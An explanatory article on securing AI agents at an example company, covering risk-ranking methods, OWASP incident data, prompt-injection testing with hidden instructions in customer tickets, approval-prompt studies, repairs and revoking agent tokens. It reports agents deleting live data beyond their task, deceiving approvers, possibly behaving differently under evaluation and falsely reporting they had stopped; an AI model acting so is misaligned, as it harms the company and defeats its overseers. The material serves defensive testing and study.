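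In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the score rises from a base of 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes from this large uplift that the agent's abilities are the main source of risk, so the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or add human oversight, before working on the technical flaw. The same reasoning applies to C.

That example also shows that much of a score can come from the agent alone. With the same factors, a hypothetical flaw of zero severity would score 6.3. AIVSS is therefore probably better for comparing agents with each other than for comparing several gaps in one agent.

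### Three other ways to rank

**Completed effect and reversibility.** The reviewer takes the maximum completed effect of each path from the map, puts irreversible effects first, and orders the rest by size. OpenAI also suggests asking which outcomes are regulated and which would be difficult to detect afterwards. A leaked customer record may be both, since whoever receives it might never disclose that they have it. This method needs no scores or probabilities, only the map and reliable information about backups and recovery. However, it ignores likelihood, so an effect that requires an elaborate attack ranks as high as one that a single email could cause.

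**Decision trees.** In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the reviewer answers a fixed series of questions that lead to a decision. The AIVSS team is drafting a version for agents and intends companies to use it together with the severity bands. A simple tree for the example company might have two questions:

1. Would serious harm remain even if the company got all its money back? If so, fix the gap this week.
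2. If not, does an enforced limit cap the total loss? If there is no such limit, fix the gap this month. Otherwise, wait for the next scheduled review.

The decision tree sets a deadline of this week for the database, payroll and customer-reply paths, and this month for the payment and refund paths. A deadline is easier to act on than a score of 8.6, and someone who disagrees can dispute a particular answer in the tree. But the tree leaves three paths tied for this week and three for this month, and the company's priorities are built into the choice of questions.

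**Expected annual loss** puts the ranking in money:

expected annual loss = expected events per year × average loss per event.

The company can compare the result with the cost of a control. If wrongful refunds cost $24,000 a year, a check that costs $10,000 and prevents most of them is worth buying. The hard part is estimating how often something will happen, especially if it has never happened before.

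### The six paths ranked three ways

The following inputs are invented. Even the base scores are guesses, because none of the six paths needs a software flaw. If a path runs through two agents, its factor sum uses the higher of the two agents' values for each factor. The dollar limits count as partial mitigation, and the threat multiplier is 0.97 for every path.

| Path | Base | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | Events per year | Loss per event |
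|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket → B → C → production database | 8.7 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | $900,000 |
| Incoming mail → A → outside recipient | 8.7 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | $300,000 |
| Ticket → B → reply | 7.1 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 4 | $1,500 |
| Ticket → B → D → payment | 7.1 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 3 | $9,000 |
| Supplier's message → D → payment | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 2 | $8,000 |
| Ticket → B → refund | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 200 | $120 |

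An event rate of 0.02 means once in 50 years. These inputs produce three different orders.

| Path | AIVSS | Rank by completed effect | Expected annual loss (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | 9.5, Critical | 1 | $18,000 (3) |
| Outside recipient | 9.4, Critical | 2 | $15,000 (5) |
| Reply | 8.6, High | 3 | $6,000 (6) |
| Payment through B | 7.2, High | 4, tied | $27,000 (1) |
| Supplier's payment | 6.9, Medium | 4, tied | $16,000 (4) |
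| Refund | 6.5, Medium | 6 | $24,000 (2) |

AIVSS rates the paths to the database and the payroll file as Critical, so it can't rank one above the other. Ranking by completed effect puts the database first because C could delete every record or pass the records to B for disclosure, and the company doesn't yet know whether its backup would survive.

Lower down, AIVSS puts wrongful refunds of up to $200 in the same band as wrongful payments of up to $10,000. It also puts the two payment paths in different bands, although both send money through the same service under the same limit. The bands differ because B, in this example, keeps some memory and behaves less predictably than D. If the reviewer had given D a 1 for non-determinism instead of 0.5, the supplier's path would have scored 7.1 and moved to High. Ranking by completed effect leaves out these details, so the two payment paths rank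 equally.

Ranking by expected loss moves refunds from last place to second, because 200 small losses add up. It moves the payroll leak down to fifth, but if the leak were twice as likely, its expected loss would be $30,000 and it would come first. If the company expected to lose its database once in 20 years instead of once in 50, that path would have an expected loss of $45,000 a year and would come first instead. Nobody at the company could tell those rates apart. The number of wrongful refunds is much easier to check, because the company can compare a month of refunds with its returns records.

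An average loss also doesn't distinguish tolerable, recurring losses from a single ruinous one. A shop may survive $24,000 of wrongful refunds every year but close after one loss of $900,000.

It therefore makes sense to use completed effect to rank the paths whose harm the company couldn't undo or survive, and expected loss to rank the others. The resulting order is the database, the payroll file, customer data in replies, payments through B, refunds, and then the supplier's payments. The first three places don't depend on guesses about frequency. The AIVSS bands are still useful for reporting these gaps to teams that already sort their work by CVSS, as long as the report includes the inputs along with the score.

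### What incident counts add

Records of past incidents are one possible replacement for invented frequencies. The best-known attempt to use them is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of security experts with contributing to the new edition. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describes it as "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents".

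The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The final ranking gives the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the experts, but they did want the data to change a risk's rank when the two clearly disagreed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes how the vote and the incident data compared.

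| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agree |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Agree |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the record |

Excessive Agency means a system can take damaging actions when its model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its three main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The example company has all three. A can send mail to any address, C has an administrator credential it doesn't need, and D approves payments on its own.

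Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list of LLM risks because it ranked high in both the expert assessments and the incident record. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal by 2026. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, but by its own figures unbounded consumption, where a system runs up excessive computing costs, climbed further, from tenth to sixth. A higher rank doesn't prove that a risk has become more common, since rank also depends on how the other risks moved.

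The recommended remedy changed little when the risk's rank changed. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, written when the risk ranked sixth, already recommended that the systems an agent uses authorise each call.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents makes them less able to find and repair their own weaknesses, and that companies should invest in fast feedback instead of more approval steps. Fast feedback could work for faults that develop slowly, but not for a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

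### Why the counts are biased

Incident counts can be hard to interpret, as the low count for prompt injection shows. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as explaining that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare, if victims didn't report them, or if nobody noticed them, as could happen with ShadowLeak. The same explanation could be given for any risk that experts fear but incident records don't show.

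Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many companies use, so a permission that one company set too broadly is unlikely to appear there. C's password, for example, would not get an entry. The PocketOS deletion became widely known because its founder chose to write about it. The incident record may therefore undercount Excessive Agency.

Some collections also count events that harmed nobody. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes published vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and reproducible findings from security tests, as well as real attacks. It also has an entry for each type of attack that a popular testing tool can run. When duplicate entries are merged, the highest severity is kept. OWASP may not have used this dataset, but anyone citing an incident count should first check what it includes.

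Sorting the records adds another source of error, because one event can fit several categories. EchoLeak involved both prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, so how it is classified affects which risk looks more common. MIT's tracker depends on language models to sort its reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers to find out whether the models sort reports as consistently as people do.

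Mandatory reporting could eventually reduce some of these biases, but Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Europe's newest reporting deadlines, which took effect in September 2026, are aimed at other problems.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not rank the company's paths, because it would count a wrongful refund and a lost database equally and would not show how many similar connections had worked safely. The OWASP list does not rank the paths either, because it ranks kinds of risk and all six paths involve Excessive Agency. OWASP's separate Top 10 for agentic applications (2025) also ranks kinds of risk, but Invicti recommends using it alongside the first list because it covers models that act through tools and memory.

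The lists are more useful for finding gaps that the reviewer has missed. Misinformation, for example, covers B's false report of a returned parcel, which leads D to pay a claim. Unbounded consumption points to a path that isn't on the company's map. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including retries of a failed step. The reviewer should add a path from customer tickets to the company's computing bill and check whether anything enforces a spending limit.

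## Testing the ranking and closing the worst gaps

The example company ranks the production database first because a customer's ticket might get C to delete it. So far, the company has only inferred this risk from a map. A test can show whether the path is open, and repeating the test after a repair can show whether the path has been closed.

### Testing a path without causing the harm

The reviewer needs a copy of the system with the same models, settings, connectors and rules, but with separate accounts and invented customers. The copy must have no working route to production. The reviewer should search it for live credentials before running anything, because PocketOS's agent was working in a staging copy when it found a token that could delete live data.

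A test of the path from tickets to the database could go like this:

1. Add harmless marker data, such as an invented customer whose record contains a phrase found nowhere else.
2. Write a ticket that a real customer might send, and hide a request to delete the marker record in it. OpenAI recommends putting harmful instructions inside otherwise useful content, which the agent has a good reason to read.
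3. Submit the ticket in the usual way, so that B and C handle it as they would a real one.
4. Look in the database for the marker record, and in its log for the attempt and the refusal.
5. Submit an honest request, such as an address change, and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise a broken connection could pass for a good control.
6. Restore the copy before the next trial, so that nothing B remembers can affect the result.

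The reviewer has to check the database itself because an agent can be wrong about what it did. Some test methods rely on the agent's responses instead. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) generate 120 hostile scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk. A model scores how the agent responds, and people review the worst results. This method needs no access to the agent's internals and can find weak spots quickly, but a response can't prove that the database accepted a call.

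*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect takes place. By that standard, the ticket test has four possible results.

| Result in the copy | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| C never attempts the deletion | The model resisted this ticket, but the database's controls remain untested |
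| C attempts it, and the database refuses and logs it | The control works for this request |
| C attempts it, and the database refuses without logging it | The control works, but nobody would learn of the attack |
| The marker record disappears | The gap is real |

If C never attempts the deletion, the reviewer should send the forbidden call directly with C's credential, as a hijacked agent would. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so C might still attempt the deletion in normal use. The direct call tests the fixed database rule, which works the same way in both settings.

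### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose the reviewer sends 100 hostile tickets and none succeeds. If each ticket has a probability p of success, the chance of 100 independent failures is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

The test therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer when there are more than about 30 trials. Medical researchers use this shortcut for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing none does not prove a treatment safe, and raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters here too, because a leak that isn't logged will count as a failed attack. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a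 formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 100 trials is 4.5%.

A 3% bound is weak assurance for a mailbox or ticket system that anyone can write to. If attackers sent B 1,000 hostile tickets a year, 30 successes would be consistent with the test. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials.

Repeating the same attack doesn't provide independent trials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models when an automated check reviewed their actions. Treating all 720 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If the ten tries at a scenario usually end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4%. The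 testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model.

Results from even a large independent sample apply only to attacks like those in it. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Attackers keep looking for whatever works, so their attacks are not a sample from any such population.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a model from October 2024. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for testing. In another experiment, trying each of five malicious tasks 25 times instead of once raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

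Those rates are out of date, but attackers who adapt still find weaknesses in newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

Testers therefore need time to adapt their attacks to the company's system. They should also keep some attacks back for the retest, because stopping new attacks is much better evidence that a fix works than stopping the attacks that prompted it. After Anthropic strengthened its automated check, Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

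CAISI also recommends looking at each malicious task separately, because an average can hide a rare success with severe consequences. The example company should report one result for each path and revise the ranking accordingly. For example, if the $10,000 payment limit did not work, both payment paths would move up.

Counting trials is less useful for a fixed rule, such as a database's refusal to let C delete tables. A single forbidden call that succeeds shows that the rule doesn't hold. The reviewer learns more by trying different forbidden calls than by repeating one.

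### Choosing a repair

Six repairs cover most gaps. They appear here roughly from the most dependable to the least.

| Repair | What it stops | Cost to the work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection | Every harm that needs it | The agent can no longer do that task | Another route leads to the same system |
| Narrow the credential | Actions outside its scope, whoever holds it | Someone has to define the scope and keep it current | Misuse within the scope, or a broader credential left within reach |
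| Split reading from acting | Outside text reaching the agent that acts | Two agents, with a fixed format between them | False values in the right format |
| Restrict destinations | Data or money going to unapproved places | New recipients have to wait | An approved destination passes the data on |
| Require approval | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Staff time and delay | People approve by habit or can't see the consequence |
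| Monitor | Further harm, once someone responds | Someone has to read the alerts | The harm is fast or irreversible |

The reviewer should first check whether anyone uses a connection, because removing an unused one has no downside. Narrowing access takes ongoing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

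To split reading from acting, the company could divide B into two agents, modeled on the "Reader" and "Actuator" roles that the Australian Signals Directorate suggests. The reader would see the ticket and produce an order number and a reason for the refund. The actuator would receive only those two fields, and only it could request the money. This would keep a hidden instruction to export the customer table from reaching the actuator, but it would not stop a false claim that the customer had returned the goods.

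No improvement to B can fully solve that last problem. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if an agent has identical information in a case where an action is right and a case where it is wrong, no policy can avoid both kinds of error. B will sometimes either pay a fraudster or refuse an honest customer. The theorem doesn't show that every company has such cases, and trusted outside verification, which for B means checking the returns record, removes the ambiguity.

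### How well people check what they approve

Approval is a tempting repair because it leaves the agent's access unchanged. It's also the repair with the most evidence about how it fails.

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved an agent's commands. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four approval screens. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading their bank transactions.

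| Study and method | Share of harmful or excessive actions that people blocked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the combined consequence | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% |

The rates probably differ partly because people saw problems more often in some studies than in others. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of Yan's 18 actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, which is closer to ordinary work. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures may not carry over to a company's staff, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and Anthropic sells the automated check it compared them with.

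Other evidence points to habit. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about larger, less frequent decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear.

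Better prompts reduce unsafe approvals, but people take longer to decide and refuse more legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt described only the next step, and people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Stating the combined effect, such as that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, reduced it to 24.2%, though people still had to judge whether that effect broke the user's instructions. The improvement from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. With the best prompt, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the ordinary one, and people refused 14.2% of legitimate requests instead of 8.3%.

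Even a good approval prompt depends on accurate information. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. The approval screen should therefore get its facts from the affected system, not from the agent's summary.

Letting people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Yan's participants could set each category of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of its excessive actions, compared with 40.3% among people who approved everything individually. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Some of these were minor, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, but the result shows that a rule set to "ask" does not reliably stop excessive actions.

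The alternative is automated review. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers they can't inspect or control. In Anthropic's study, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

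The example company should have its database and payment service refuse any request that breaks a fixed rule, and reserve human approval for a few consequential actions. Each approval prompt should include the records, amount or recipient involved, the source of the request, and whether the action is reversible. The company can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse.

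### The example company after repairs

The company starts with the database and takes away C's administrator password. Staff requests now run with the rights of the person asking. Requests from B use an account that can change only delivery addresses, and only after the database has confirmed that the customer placed the order. C returns only a confirmation to B. The database holds any deletion until an engineer approves it, and C cannot access the backup.

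Agent A loses access to the payroll folder and searches only what the person asking is allowed to open. It can send messages freely to colleagues but can only draft messages to outsiders, and the program that shows its answers no longer loads outside images or links. Agent B can look up only the signed-in customer's records. The payment service checks refunds and payments against returns, orders and deliveries, and limits refunds to $1,000 a day and other payments to $20,000 a day.

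The next table shows the expected-loss calculation again with new invented inputs, assuming that the record checks prevent nine in ten wrongful refunds and payments.

| Path | Worst effect left | Loss a year before | Loss a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | Bad changes within one employee's rights, which the backup can reverse | $18,000 | 0.02 × $25,000 = $500 |
| Outside recipient | Private mail or files reach a stranger because someone sends a bad draft | $15,000 | 0.05 × 55% × $60,000 = $1,650 |
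| Reply | Another customer's details, if a record is attached to the wrong account | $6,000 | 0.2 × $1,500 = $300 |
| Payment through B | Payments based on false records, up to the daily limit | $27,000 | 0.3 × $9,000 = $2,700 |
| Refund | Refunds based on false records, up to the daily limit | $24,000 | 20 × $120 = $2,400 |
| Supplier's payment | Payments based on false records, up to the daily limit | $16,000 | 0.2 × $8,000 = $1,600 |

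The total falls from $106,000 to $9,150. These amounts are only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate them, but tests can confirm the worst effects and justify a lower mitigation factor in AIVSS.

A's path to an outside recipient also moves to first place by completed effect, because it leads to the largest irreversible disclosure. It also relies on the weakest control. The calculation assumes that staff send 55% of bad drafts, the rate for an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. If staff missed as many as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss would be about $2,600. The company could reduce the loss further by keeping mail from unknown senders out of any prompt that contains internal files.

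### Stopping an agent and revoking its tokens

The repaired company also needs to know it can shut C down. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, and two drills on the copy show why.

In one drill, the reviewer starts C on a batch of test orders, stops its process, and then uses its token from another machine. If the token still opens a test record, anyone with a copy of it can use C's access after C has stopped. In the other drill, the reviewer revokes the token while C is working but leaves the process running. If test orders keep changing, the database may have checked the token only when the session began, or C may have handed the work to another service.

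Responders therefore have to stop C, revoke every token issued to it or on its behalf, end its open sessions and cancel any work it has passed on. They should then watch the database for further changes, because a message saying the agent has stopped isn't proof that it has, as *Ring-0 by Default* found with Claude Code.

OpenAI recommends that companies automate only containment steps they have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. For C, software could safely suspend the account after a burst of refused deletions. An engineer should decide whether to restore the backup, since restoring it could erase legitimate changes.

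### How widely to deploy agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the company followed that advice, it might close D. Under OpenAI's August guide, the company could use D to pay invoices that match approved orders, within limits that are enforced even when the agent is mistaken.

The agencies argue that nobody can yet validate agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter test results, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Standards and security tools are immature, and risks can combine in ways that are hard to predict. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the task is needed at all. Their audience includes operators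 of critical infrastructure, where one failure can harm many people.

OpenAI's case relies on limits built into the systems that agents affect. A payment service can reject an unapproved invoice without predicting what the agent will do, so a company doesn't have to wait for perfect tests of the agent. OpenAI also worries that controls that obstruct legitimate work will push staff towards tools with less oversight. Under its proposed "expansion gate", a company that wants to give an agent more reach first documents how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions, and which actions need approval. OpenAI benefits commercially from wider use, while the agencies don't bear the loss when a company gives up useful work.

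In practice they are closer than this suggests. The agencies also recommend expanding access in phases and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. Respondents to the consultation that Riggs and colleagues summarise say security concerns are already slowing adoption.

Severe harm despite enforced, well-tested limits would support the agencies' position. EchoLeak is a modest example, because an approved site passed data on despite an enforced browser rule. The PocketOS and Replit deletions don't settle the question, since neither company had an enforced limit on the action that caused the damage. OpenAI's position would be stronger if records showed that many agents had worked within such limits for long periods and caused no more losses than staff or ordinary software doing the same tasks. Those records would have to include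 successful tasks as well as failures.

Without such records, the agencies' advice is the safer default wherever a company couldn't reverse or survive the loss. C's old administrator access fails under either approach. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for B's small refunds, which are checked against the returns record and capped each day. D is the hardest to decide. The company could start by letting it prepare payments but requiring a person to release them.

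### Changes that require a new review

An approval covers only the system that the reviewer tested. Five changes should suspend it for the affected paths.

| Change | What it could open | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | An action or exit that the agent lacked, alone or combined with its other tools | Every path through the agent, including combinations of tools |
| New data source | More sensitive data, or text from a new group of writers | Who can write to it, and whether marker data can leave |
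| New model | Weaknesses that the old model lacked | Attacks adapted to the new model, as well as the old ones |
| New credential | Wider scope or longer access | Forbidden calls sent directly, and revocation |
| New agent | Messages and authority that were not on the map | The map itself, then each new path |

OpenAI adds greater autonomy and a new execution environment to the list. A supplier can make either change without adding a tool or replacing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans and said it planned to do the same later for business customers. A company whose safety case depends on a person approving each command would lose that control unless an administrator had locked the setting. The reviewer should record the approval mode alongside the agent's permissions and check it after every update.
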